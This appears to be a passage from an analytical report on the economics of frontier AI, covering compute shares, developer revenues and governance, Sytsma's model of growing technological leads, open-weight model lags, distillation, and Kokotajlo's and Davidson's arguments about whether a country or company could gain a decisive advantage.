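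OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Both companies rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

Some of that money then goes to chip makers. Epoch AI finds that most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, whose chips carry relatively high profit margins. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* describes an estimate that official figures have understated US economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of Nvidia's American income.

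The owners of data centres can also charge more when compute is scarce. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May. That month, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another. xAI also develops AI, so part of Anthropic's revenue was going to a competitor. But the cloud providers have heavy costs too. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

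### How much of the compute each developer has

No developer has enough compute to leave customers without an alternative. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. The shares below assume that about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide, Epoch's reference estimate from May.

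| Developer | Median estimate, H100 equivalents | Approximate share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |

Together, these five developers had less than 40 per cent of the total, and the uncertainty is large enough that Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. The rest of the total ran open models, image generators, recommendation systems and much else.

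This could change within a few years. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute, grow their capacity a third faster than the world does, and together hold about 80 per cent after five years. But the faster they grow, the more they depend on total production, and spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year. CNAS warns that concentration among model developers and infrastructure companies may increase as suppliers and customers merge their operations or finance one another.

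Smaller rivals can limit prices without earning much themselves. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. But if customers could switch to one of their models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to take its price into account. A rival with no spare compute, or one whose models customers distrust, would have much less effect on prices.

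### Could the first developer collect the whole wage bill?

In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) attributes this expectation to many heads of AI companies and their investors. The sums involved are about $9 trillion a year in white-collar pay in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. Graylin, a technology executive and investor who has profited from the AI boom, thinks nobody will collect that money.

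Graylin's main example is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes xAI. SpaceX estimated its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia, in the documents for its share offering (Fortune, 2026). AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of that, including $22.7 trillion for business applications. Graylin notes that the global market for information technology and software is only $5 trillion to $6 trillion, and infers that the rest must come from replacing white-collar workers. That is a reasonable explanation for the size of the estimate, but it doesn't establish that SpaceX expects to collect the money. A total addressable market is the maximum revenue available (Reuters, *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI*, 2026), and a company would have to win every customer to get it.

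Even a developer with a monopoly would find it difficult to collect the full wage bill of the workers its AI replaced. It would have to charge each customer almost exactly what that customer's workers cost, which for an accounts clerk may be $50,000 a year in one country and $5,000 in another. It would also have to stop customers paying the low price from reselling to those paying the high one, and keep wages from falling as its AI replaced people.

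A rough calculation shows how much a rival could reduce the developer's rent. Suppose AI can do half of the world's white-collar work, employers now pay $15 trillion a year for that half, and wages for it fall by a third. A monopolist could then charge at most $10 trillion a year. If running the AI costs $5 for every $75 of work at today's wages, as in the earlier example, the total cost is $1 trillion and the rent is up to $9 trillion. If an equally good rival charged $8 for the same work and had enough compute to serve everyone, the developer's revenue would be at most $1.6 trillion and its rent at most $600 billion.

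Applying Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent to the full $30 trillion gives a similar figure, $660 billion. His estimate covers the whole life of an innovation, so it does not strictly apply to a single year. Either amount is about nine or ten times Anthropic's current annual revenue. The monopolist's $9 trillion would be roughly 8 per cent of world output. Competition would therefore leave a developer extremely rich for a company, but probably far from economic dominance.

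Graylin also cites a study of 51 successful AI deployments, which he conducted with Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson. The median productivity gain was 71 per cent where AI handled the work and passed difficult cases to people. He argues that the firms using the AI captured this gain and that lower prices will eventually pass it on to consumers. But the results depended heavily on how well firms reorganised their work, and a drop-in replacement would make that reorganisation unnecessary. The firms' expertise would then matter less, and the ability to switch to another supplier would protect them instead.

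Graylin expected Anthropic's rapid revenue growth to slow as the novelty wore off and cheaper alternatives appeared. In May he put its annual revenue rate at $44 billion, and the third-quarter figure implies a rate of about $68 billion. So far, customers are buying enough to keep revenue growing even as the price of a given level of ability falls. But $68 billion is about a quarter of one per cent of the world's white-collar pay.

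### Using the AI instead of selling it

A developer could also keep its best systems for itself and use them to design drugs, trade shares, write software to sell or carry out AI research. CNAS counts internal use as one of the four markets open to AI companies, alongside businesses, consumers and governments.

When compute is scarce, each task the developer runs for itself takes the place of one it could sell. Both cost the same to run, so the developer gains more from internal use when the result is worth more to it than the price a customer would pay. In our example, that price is $75 if the developer has a monopoly and $8 if it has an equally good rival. Strong competition therefore makes selling less attractive compared with internal use.

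However, a developer that has lost its monopoly cannot restore it by keeping its AI in-house. Suppose the developer opens an accounting firm staffed by AI clerks. It can charge what human accountants charge only until other firms rent equally good clerks from a rival at $8 a task. Internal use pays best when others cannot easily copy the result, or when it makes the developer's later work more valuable. AI research may meet both conditions. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the rest for serving users.

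Keeping a system private can also protect a lead, since rivals can't train on the output of a model they can't use. The developer should add the value of that protection to the value of whatever the system produces internally. If extending the lead by a few months were worth hundreds of billions of dollars, giving up a year of sales could make sense.

Stopping sales altogether would be very expensive, though. Anthropic would give up $68 billion a year in revenue at its third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion in October. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The sale raised about $93.5 billion before fees, and most of that money went to the company, so it might have about $220 billion to spend. Its compute spending is about $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually. If that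 growth continued without any revenue, the money would last only about a year and a half, even without counting staff pay. Investors might provide more, but only if they believed the private system would eventually earn it back.

A developer can avoid most of this cost by selling its second-best system. If customers would pay $20 a task for the newest model and $12 for the previous one, and both cost the same to run, the developer gives up $8 a task by holding back the newest. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026 while selling other models, but it did so because Mythos had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. CNAS warns that governments may find it hard to manage the risks of systems that companies use only internally. A developer's revenue would also be a poor measure of its capabilities if it kept such systems.

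### Who owns the wealth and who controls it

After the developer pays its suppliers, lenders and taxes, what remains belongs to its shareholders, not its chief executive. But people other than the shareholders may decide how to use that wealth.

Anthropic separates voting control from the right to profits. Its public shareholders have one vote for each share, while many of its business partners hold shares with no votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders control a company that holds a single special share. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, but gives no right to any of the profits. The founders can also own ordinary shares, which do entitle them to part of Anthropic's wealth.

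Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and the trust's shares carry no economic rights. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct.

These arrangements let a few people direct far more wealth than they own. Shareholders who disagree with the founders can sell their shares but cannot outvote them. The trust is a check on the founders, although Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

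## When an early lead grows and when it fades

Technological leads have usually faded, and Sytsma's report for RAND sets out what would have to be true for a lead in AI to last. In Sytsma's model, a lead usually keeps growing if better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and rarely does otherwise. The closest followers have stayed a few months behind the leader since 2024.

### Two blocs and three gaps

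The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each could be a single country or an alliance. The leader may be ahead in the quality of its technology (x), in how widely it has adopted AI (z), and in how much hardware it has to run AI on (h). These gaps result in a gap in income per person (y). All four gaps are natural logarithms of the ratio of leader to follower, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

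The deployment gap, z, compares the leader's effective workforce with the follower's. If an AI worker is as productive as a person, a follower with one AI worker per person has two workers' worth of labour per head, a leader with three has four, and the gap is 0.69. In the simulations, Sytsma lets an AI worker be up to 16 times as productive as a person, because it can work all week and may also work faster.

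Three equations give the yearly rate at which each gap changes:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The last column of the table gives the values for a scenario that Sytsma calls the "stable gap".

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | "Stable gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if imitation shrinks it, positive if it feeds itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
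| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| β | How much the leader's technology gains from wider deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| μ | How strongly extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 | 0.05 |
| τ | How hard a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
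| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each | 0.5 each |

A λ of −0.15 means that a gap left to itself would halve in a little under five years. The leader learns only from AI that it runs, so the technology equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. If the leader tries to deploy more than its hardware advantage allows, τ pulls the deployment gap back.

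In the simulations, the head starts last 3 to 24 months and then fade. A 24-month head start makes the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's. Once the head start has faded, the outcome depends only on the feedback between the gaps.

If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is y = x + z, or x + h when hardware is the limit. If they respond slowly, factories and machines arrive later, so the income gap takes longer to appear. But when chips are plentiful, slow investment cannot turn a growing lead into a fading one.

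### Two ways a lead can feed itself

If λx is positive, the technology gap grows by itself. People usually have this case in mind when they talk about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems. But a lead can also grow when λx is negative and imitation is steadily eroding it.

Suppose that the head starts are over and chips are plentiful. Better technology widens deployment, and wider deployment improves the technology. A technology gap of 1 adds ρ a year to the deployment gap, while the deployment gap loses |λz| times its own size. The two balance when the deployment gap is ρ/|λz|. By the same reasoning, a deployment gap of that size can sustain a technology gap β/|λx| times as large. If the technology gap at the end of this loop is larger than the 1 it started with, the lead grows. That happens when

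βρ > λx·λz

The two minus signs on the right cancel, so the condition holds when learning multiplied by deployment feedback exceeds the product of the two decay rates. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

When chips are scarce, the leader cannot deploy more AI just because its AI is better. It has to earn more, spend the money on chips and data centres, and then learn from the AI that runs on them. The deployment that counts is now h, and the income gap is x + h, so the hardware gap gains μ(x + h) a year and loses |λh|·h. A technology gap of 1 can therefore sustain a hardware gap of μ/(|λh| − μ), which in turn can sustain a technology gap β/|λx| times as large. The lead grows if

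βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

In this reinvestment loop, the shortage of chips protects the leader, because the follower has less income with which to buy them.

### Chips as a brake

The "stable gap" values show how much the supply of chips can matter. With plentiful chips, βρ is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which exceeds the product of the decay rates, 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the lead grows. The logarithm of the gap grows by about 13 per cent a year, so a bloc that was twice as rich as its rival would be four times as rich after about five years and sixteen times as rich after about ten.

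When chips are scarce, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the other side of the condition is 0.15 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.015. The lead now fades, although the technology, the rate of imitation and the amount learned from deployment are unchanged. Better technology used to widen deployment directly, at a rate of 0.4, but now does so only through income and construction, at a rate of 0.05.

Convergence in this model is slow, though, and a lead can last longer than most people's careers. With these values, the gap takes about 32 years to halve, so a bloc that started twice as rich would still be about 1.4 times as rich then.

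Whether the lead grows also depends on how much the leader reinvests. Sytsma chose the range for μ to represent spending between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, and the "stable gap" value corresponds to about 5 per cent. If the leader raised that to 6.5 per cent and nothing else changed, the lead would start to grow. At 10 per cent, a β of 0.075 would be enough, but at 1 per cent β would have to exceed 2.1, and Sytsma considered only values from 0 to 1. Current spending on AI chips and data centres is a little under 1 per cent of world output, but it would be a few per cent of GDP for a large economy that did most of it. At 3 per cent, β would have to be above 0.6. Nobody knows whether it is, since Sytsma found no empirical basis for estimating it.

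Hardware does seem to be a constraint now. In June 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported an Epoch AI analysis in which demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of compute. In the model, however, hardware binds only if the leader's advantage in desired deployment is larger than its advantage in hardware, so a leader with far more chips than its rival could keep widening its lead for some time during a worldwide shortage. Sytsma finds that leads that begin with the flywheel usually reach a hardware limit as deployment expands, and then depend on reinvestment.

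### What happened in 4,000 simulated races

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random parameter values. In about 21 per cent of the runs the lead faded. In about 51 per cent the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. The other 28 per cent also count mathematically as growing leads, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower, so a growing lead may fall far short of economic dominance.

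A hundredfold gap in output would be extreme. To reach it from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If the leader then spent 10 per cent of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire annual output.

Longer head starts made the hundredfold gap more common. Depending on how fast investment responded, 39 to 46 per cent of runs reached it with a three-month head start, and 58 to 62 per cent did with a 24-month head start. But the share of leads that faded stayed close to 20 per cent throughout. In this model, the length of the head start mostly affects how large a growing lead becomes and has little effect on whether a lead grows.

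Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λx. Another 80 runs reached it through reinvestment, and two through the flywheel alone. In a companion post, Sytsma gives median times to reach the gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest run took about three years.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do if it waited until the leader was five times as rich. The more effective response, "full-stack denial", represents measures to restrict the leader's access to advanced chips, limit its construction of new infrastructure and slow its research. In its strong form, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 11.5 per cent of those with it. Trying to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented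 such a gap in 19.3 per cent and 0.8 per cent of these cases respectively.

These results partly reflect how Sytsma defined the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so a λx of 0.3 falls only to 0.24, and the technology gap keeps reinforcing itself. The test provides little evidence about a policy that could stop the self-reinforcement altogether. It also assumes that the follower can restrict something the leader needs, whereas under today's chip controls the leader, the United States, is restricting China. Acting sooner helped in the simulations, but even then strong denial prevented only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved self-reinforcing technology.

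### Where the percentages come from

These results depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for λx, so they don't support a 51 per cent chance that one bloc will become a hundred times as rich as the other. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and technology is self-reinforcing when λx is above zero. That choice alone made technology self-reinforcing in 62.5 per cent of the draws.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5 per cent. Someone who thought there was only a one-in-ten chance of self-reinforcing technology, but accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges, would expect about 13 per cent of runs to reach that gap instead of 51.

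Even the 78 per cent depends on how far above zero the range extends. Sytsma based the upper limit on an estimate that AI software currently doubles in effectiveness about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma then assumed that automated AI research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of it would matter for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a gap between the blocs after imitation. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.5. No measurement supports the figure of a quarter. If only an eighth of the speed-up remained, the upper limit would be about 0.26, and fewer than half of the draws would have self-reinforcing technology.

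The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research. λx concerns the gap between leader and follower. If both automate their research at about the same time, both speed up, and the gap need not drive its own growth in the way Sytsma's upper limit assumes. The growing use of AI agents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own research may therefore be evidence that AI progress as a whole reinforces itself, without being evidence that λx is positive.

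### What the model leaves out

Sytsma's main results assume that AI workers are perfect substitutes for human workers. Without that assumption, a runaway lead is still possible, according to an appendix. But while people still do a meaningful share of the work, each additional AI worker adds less to output, and the feedback loops that run through deployment weaken.

The equations are also linear, with fixed parameters. In reality, a follower might catch up faster the further behind it was, because it would have more to copy. Sytsma notes that a runaway lead would then settle at a very large but finite gap. The model also omits trade in AI services and alliances against the leader. If a follower's firms could rent the leader's AI, the deployment gap would be smaller, even if the follower never learned to build such AI itself.

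Sytsma also draws the parameters independently, although some of them are probably connected. A developer that sells its AI everywhere learns more from its customers, which raises β, but also gives rivals more chances to study and copy its product, which makes λx more negative. The simulations may therefore include too many runs that combine a lot of learning from deployment with slow imitation.

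The report says a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance". It leaves open whether a much richer bloc could compel others to do anything, and says the advantage need not be permanent. Even if all the model's parameters were right, it would support the third premise of the argument and much of the fourth, but not the fifth or sixth.

### How far behind the followers are

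How fast a technology gap closes depends on imitation and independent discovery, and the best current evidence on both comes from open-weight AI models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run, test and modify the models. An open-weight model's lag is the time between the best proprietary model first reaching a score and the open-weight model matching it.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

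Other measures show longer lags. Epoch AI found that the followers were an average of four months behind between January and May 2026, a gap in ability about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The followers lag further in specialised work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK government's AI testers estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

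Estimates of the lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer lags may be more accurate. Raschka points out that proprietary developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the real lag longer still.

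The gap shows no clear trend. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks instead found that the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's average widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Kimi K3 then did so well in July that Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead of six to twelve months that American policymakers had relied on might be gone. Together, these findings fit a roughly steady gap of several months better than one that is vanishing or growing rapidly.

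Leads among the top American companies are shorter. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis on 28 October 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 replaced it before the end of November. A company that leads for only a few weeks has little time to use that lead to gain other advantages. A lasting advantage is therefore more plausible for the United States than for any one of these companies.

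These comparisons cover only x, the technology gap. DeepSeek-R1 impressed people because a Chinese company working under American export controls seemed to have matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma accepts that this showed the capability gap could close, but points out that a more efficient model does not give its developer more data centres or customers. The revenue figures support this point, since China's leading developers are only a few months behind OpenAI and Anthropic in technology but very far behind in sales.

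### Learning from the leader's own product

Followers stay close partly because the leader sells them access to its model, which they can use to catch up through distillation. In distillation, a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This takes far less compute than the rival needed to discover how to produce such answers.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. Reuters noted that this could undercut American restrictions on chip sales, because developers can build on capabilities their rivals have already paid for.

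The United States and its AI companies are now trying to prevent this. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a new rule the Commerce Department introduced in November 2026, while American developers clamped down on methods that Chinese companies had long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, to limits on overseas data centres together with blocks on distillation.

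Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses access to overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Moonshot model is still about two months behind when it comes out, the lag just before the next release would be about eight months with a six-month interval and 14 months with a 12-month one. Other Chinese developers might release something better in the meantime, unless the same restrictions held them back.

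The lags measured so far come from a period when followers could rent foreign chips and query the leaders' models fairly freely. If the new restrictions work, future lags will be longer than past ones. If the lag stays the same despite them, that would be good evidence that followers can keep up by their own efforts.

### A lead in time and a lead in ideas

The gap in ability between a leader and a follower can grow even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. If AI software doubles in effectiveness every six months, a follower that is three months behind has software about 70 per cent as effective as the leader's. If progress became four times as fast, the same three-month lag would leave the follower with software only a quarter as effective. In Sytsma's equations, this would count as a self-reinforcing technology gap.

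The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even gradual AI progress could give someone a decisive strategic advantage. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later improved the argument and explained what was wrong with it. "Soft takeoff" here means that AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thinks that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology has plausibly been enough to dominate the world. At the faster pace, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in the technology industry.

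The leader would also have to keep its lead for several years. Kokotajlo originally thought it could do this by using every idea that others published while keeping its own discoveries secret, so that it always had more ideas to work with than anyone else. Britain failed to keep its industrial secrets, but it was trying to protect a whole economy's secrets for decades, while a company would have to protect only its own for a few years.

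A lead in ideas gives the leader less time when rivals discover ideas faster, so it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its closest rival discovers 100 ideas a year. The rival is three years behind. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival discovers 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months behind. The leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

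Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds ahead of the other. If both projects rely entirely on their own ideas, the distance between the cars grows, but the leader is still three seconds ahead at full speed. If 90 per cent of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, so the distance grows only slightly and the lead in time shrinks a lot. Kokotajlo concluded that his "original argument was wrong", although the review still defends the claim that a short lead could be decisive when progress is fast.

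The AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised a different objection, that a project that hoards its technology will fall behind competitors that sell theirs and use the income to develop more. Kokotajlo replied that AI projects can run on investors' money for years. That is harder at today's compute costs, which Anthropic could probably cover for only about a year and a half without revenue. Christiano's objection is weaker if a developer can sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, though distillation makes this difficult.

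Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. A state can tax a growing economy to pay for research that it keeps secret, so it does not have to choose between selling and hoarding as a company does. Kokotajlo suggested that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it carried out 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. No developer is known to be near that share, although OpenAI has about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute and its share of the relevant research could be larger.

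## Whether a country or a company could outgrow the rest of the world

Large countries don't usually grow faster than small ones. Tom Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that this would change once AI and robots could do all cognitive and physical work. The largest economy might then grow fastest, and could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone. Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a company is less likely to succeed.

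### Growth that speeds up with size

Suppose the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both double every 30 years. A century from now, it will still be eight times as large. Davidson expects full automation to break this pattern by adding the loop from output to AI workers and back to output. Economies already have other feedback loops, such as the one from output to research to better technology. He thinks that together these loops would make growth accelerate as an economy expanded, and illustrates this with the equation

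Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If the follower starts at 1 and the leader at 2, then by the time kt reaches 0.4 the follower has grown to 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the leader to 2/0.2, or 10. The leader is now six times as large as the follower, up from twice as large. If the follower initially grew at 3 per cent a year, this would take about 13 years. By then the leader would be growing at 30 per cent a year and the follower at 5 per cent.

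When kt reaches 0.5, the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth. A leader with a small margin would need that period to be long. By the same equation, a bloc with 51 per cent of world output would have to grow about 25-fold before it was twice as large as the rest of the world.

As with AI software, a constant lag in time can become a growing gap in size. In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If the lag stays the same once output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. Growth would have to be very fast by today's standards for a country to pull this far ahead, but output would not have to double every few weeks.

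All this holds only if each country's growth depends on its own size or technology. If every country got the same robots on the same day, growth would jump everywhere at once and the leader's share of world output would not change.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded among themselves, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow the United States. A leader therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

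Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output also rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of world output. The same calculation would raise China's share from a fifth to two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and left 92 per cent of the world economy elsewhere, so it offers little evidence that a country already producing a quarter of world output could multiply its relative size by eight.

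An alliance would need less growth than a single country to produce more than the rest of the world. Davidson's rough figures for shares of world output are 25 per cent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for the United Kingdom, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. These add up to 50.5 per cent, so the alliance would lose its majority if Australia left.

Breaking off trade would also reduce output, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its output then doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. The leader might only need to threaten a break, since other countries might then accept terms of trade that let it pull ahead. It could also reduce its trade gradually and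 accept slower growth for a while.

The losses might not be equal, though. Suppose a leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output, then loses three-quarters of its production because it can't make some of the equipment its chip factories need, while everyone else loses half. The leader now produces 15 units and the others produce 20, so the others are on course to outgrow it.

### Copying

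Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to his argument. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. Buyers can take chips, phones and robots apart to copy them. Copying can also start before a product is on sale. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more compute on each answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

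Stopping this would require a government to act against its own companies' interests. When an American firm sells a robot to a German one, both firms gain. But German engineers also learn how to build such robots, which reduces America's future share of world output, and neither firm has a reason to care about that. The US government would have to ban the sale or make Germany pay for what its engineers would learn. Davidson thinks making Germany pay is possible in principle but would take very impressive coordination.

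Even without copying, much of the new industry might be built abroad. AI's cognitive labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI system might therefore direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would build more robots in Germany. If AI companies competed with each other, the German firm might keep most of the profit, whereas a monopolist could take most of it and might eventually buy the factory too. But the German government could still tax any industry located in Germany.

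Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates copying. If AI sped up progress 100-fold in one country, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to work out how its products were made, and by then the products would be obsolete. Spies would also have few people to recruit at a company that had replaced its staff with AI. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI as well, which might speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention. Kokotajlo answered that, at that pace, AI six months behind the leader's would be much less capable. Davidson accepted that the gap could be this large during a rapid burst of software progress, but he expects the burst to end, after which followers would soon have AI about as good. If building up industry took many more years, they would have time to catch up.

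So the two disagree mostly about whether the leader could build most of the new physical economy before followers had comparable AI. For now, followers are only months behind and can rent the leaders' models, which favours Davidson's view.

Davidson doubts that the United States would make the necessary effort under its present system of government. It would have to shut out other democracies and make everyone poorer, including Americans, to gain a larger share of world output. He sees two ways it might still happen. A small group could seize power, use AI to run the government and block any trade that spread technology. More plausibly, the United States and its allies could extend today's export controls on chips and try to outgrow only authoritarian countries. China and its partners could do the same if China took the lead. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson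 and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race that follows.

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would have reason to worry that some of its own members would break away. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody starts. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that within a single country the government could stop a group from breaking away. But no single country produces half of world output, and the alliance that does has no common government to prevent a split.

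### A company's race against its rivals

A company would start from a much smaller economic base than a country. In Davidson's scenario, it first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by being the first to automate its own research. It keeps the monopoly by buying most of the world's compute, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. By then AI would be doing almost all the world's cognitive work, and the company would control almost all of it. No developer today has anywhere near a majority of the world's compute.

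The company would then have to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world has before a rival caught up in AI. Davidson estimates the world's productive capital at $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. The company could not buy that much, so it would have to build factories and robots that built more of themselves. Davidson generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion and has nine months left. To reach $400 trillion in that time, its capital would have to double about 8.6 times.

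| Doubling time | Time for $1 trillion to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|
| 1 month | just under 9 months |
| 3 months | about 2 years and 2 months |
| 1 year | about 8.6 years |
| 2 years | about 17 years |

The table holds everyone else's capital constant at $400 trillion, which is reasonable over nine months but not over nine years. If the rest of the world's capital doubled every two years while the company's doubled every year, the company would need about 17 years to overtake it. The starting sum matters less than the doubling time, since a company that began with $250 billion would need only two more doublings.

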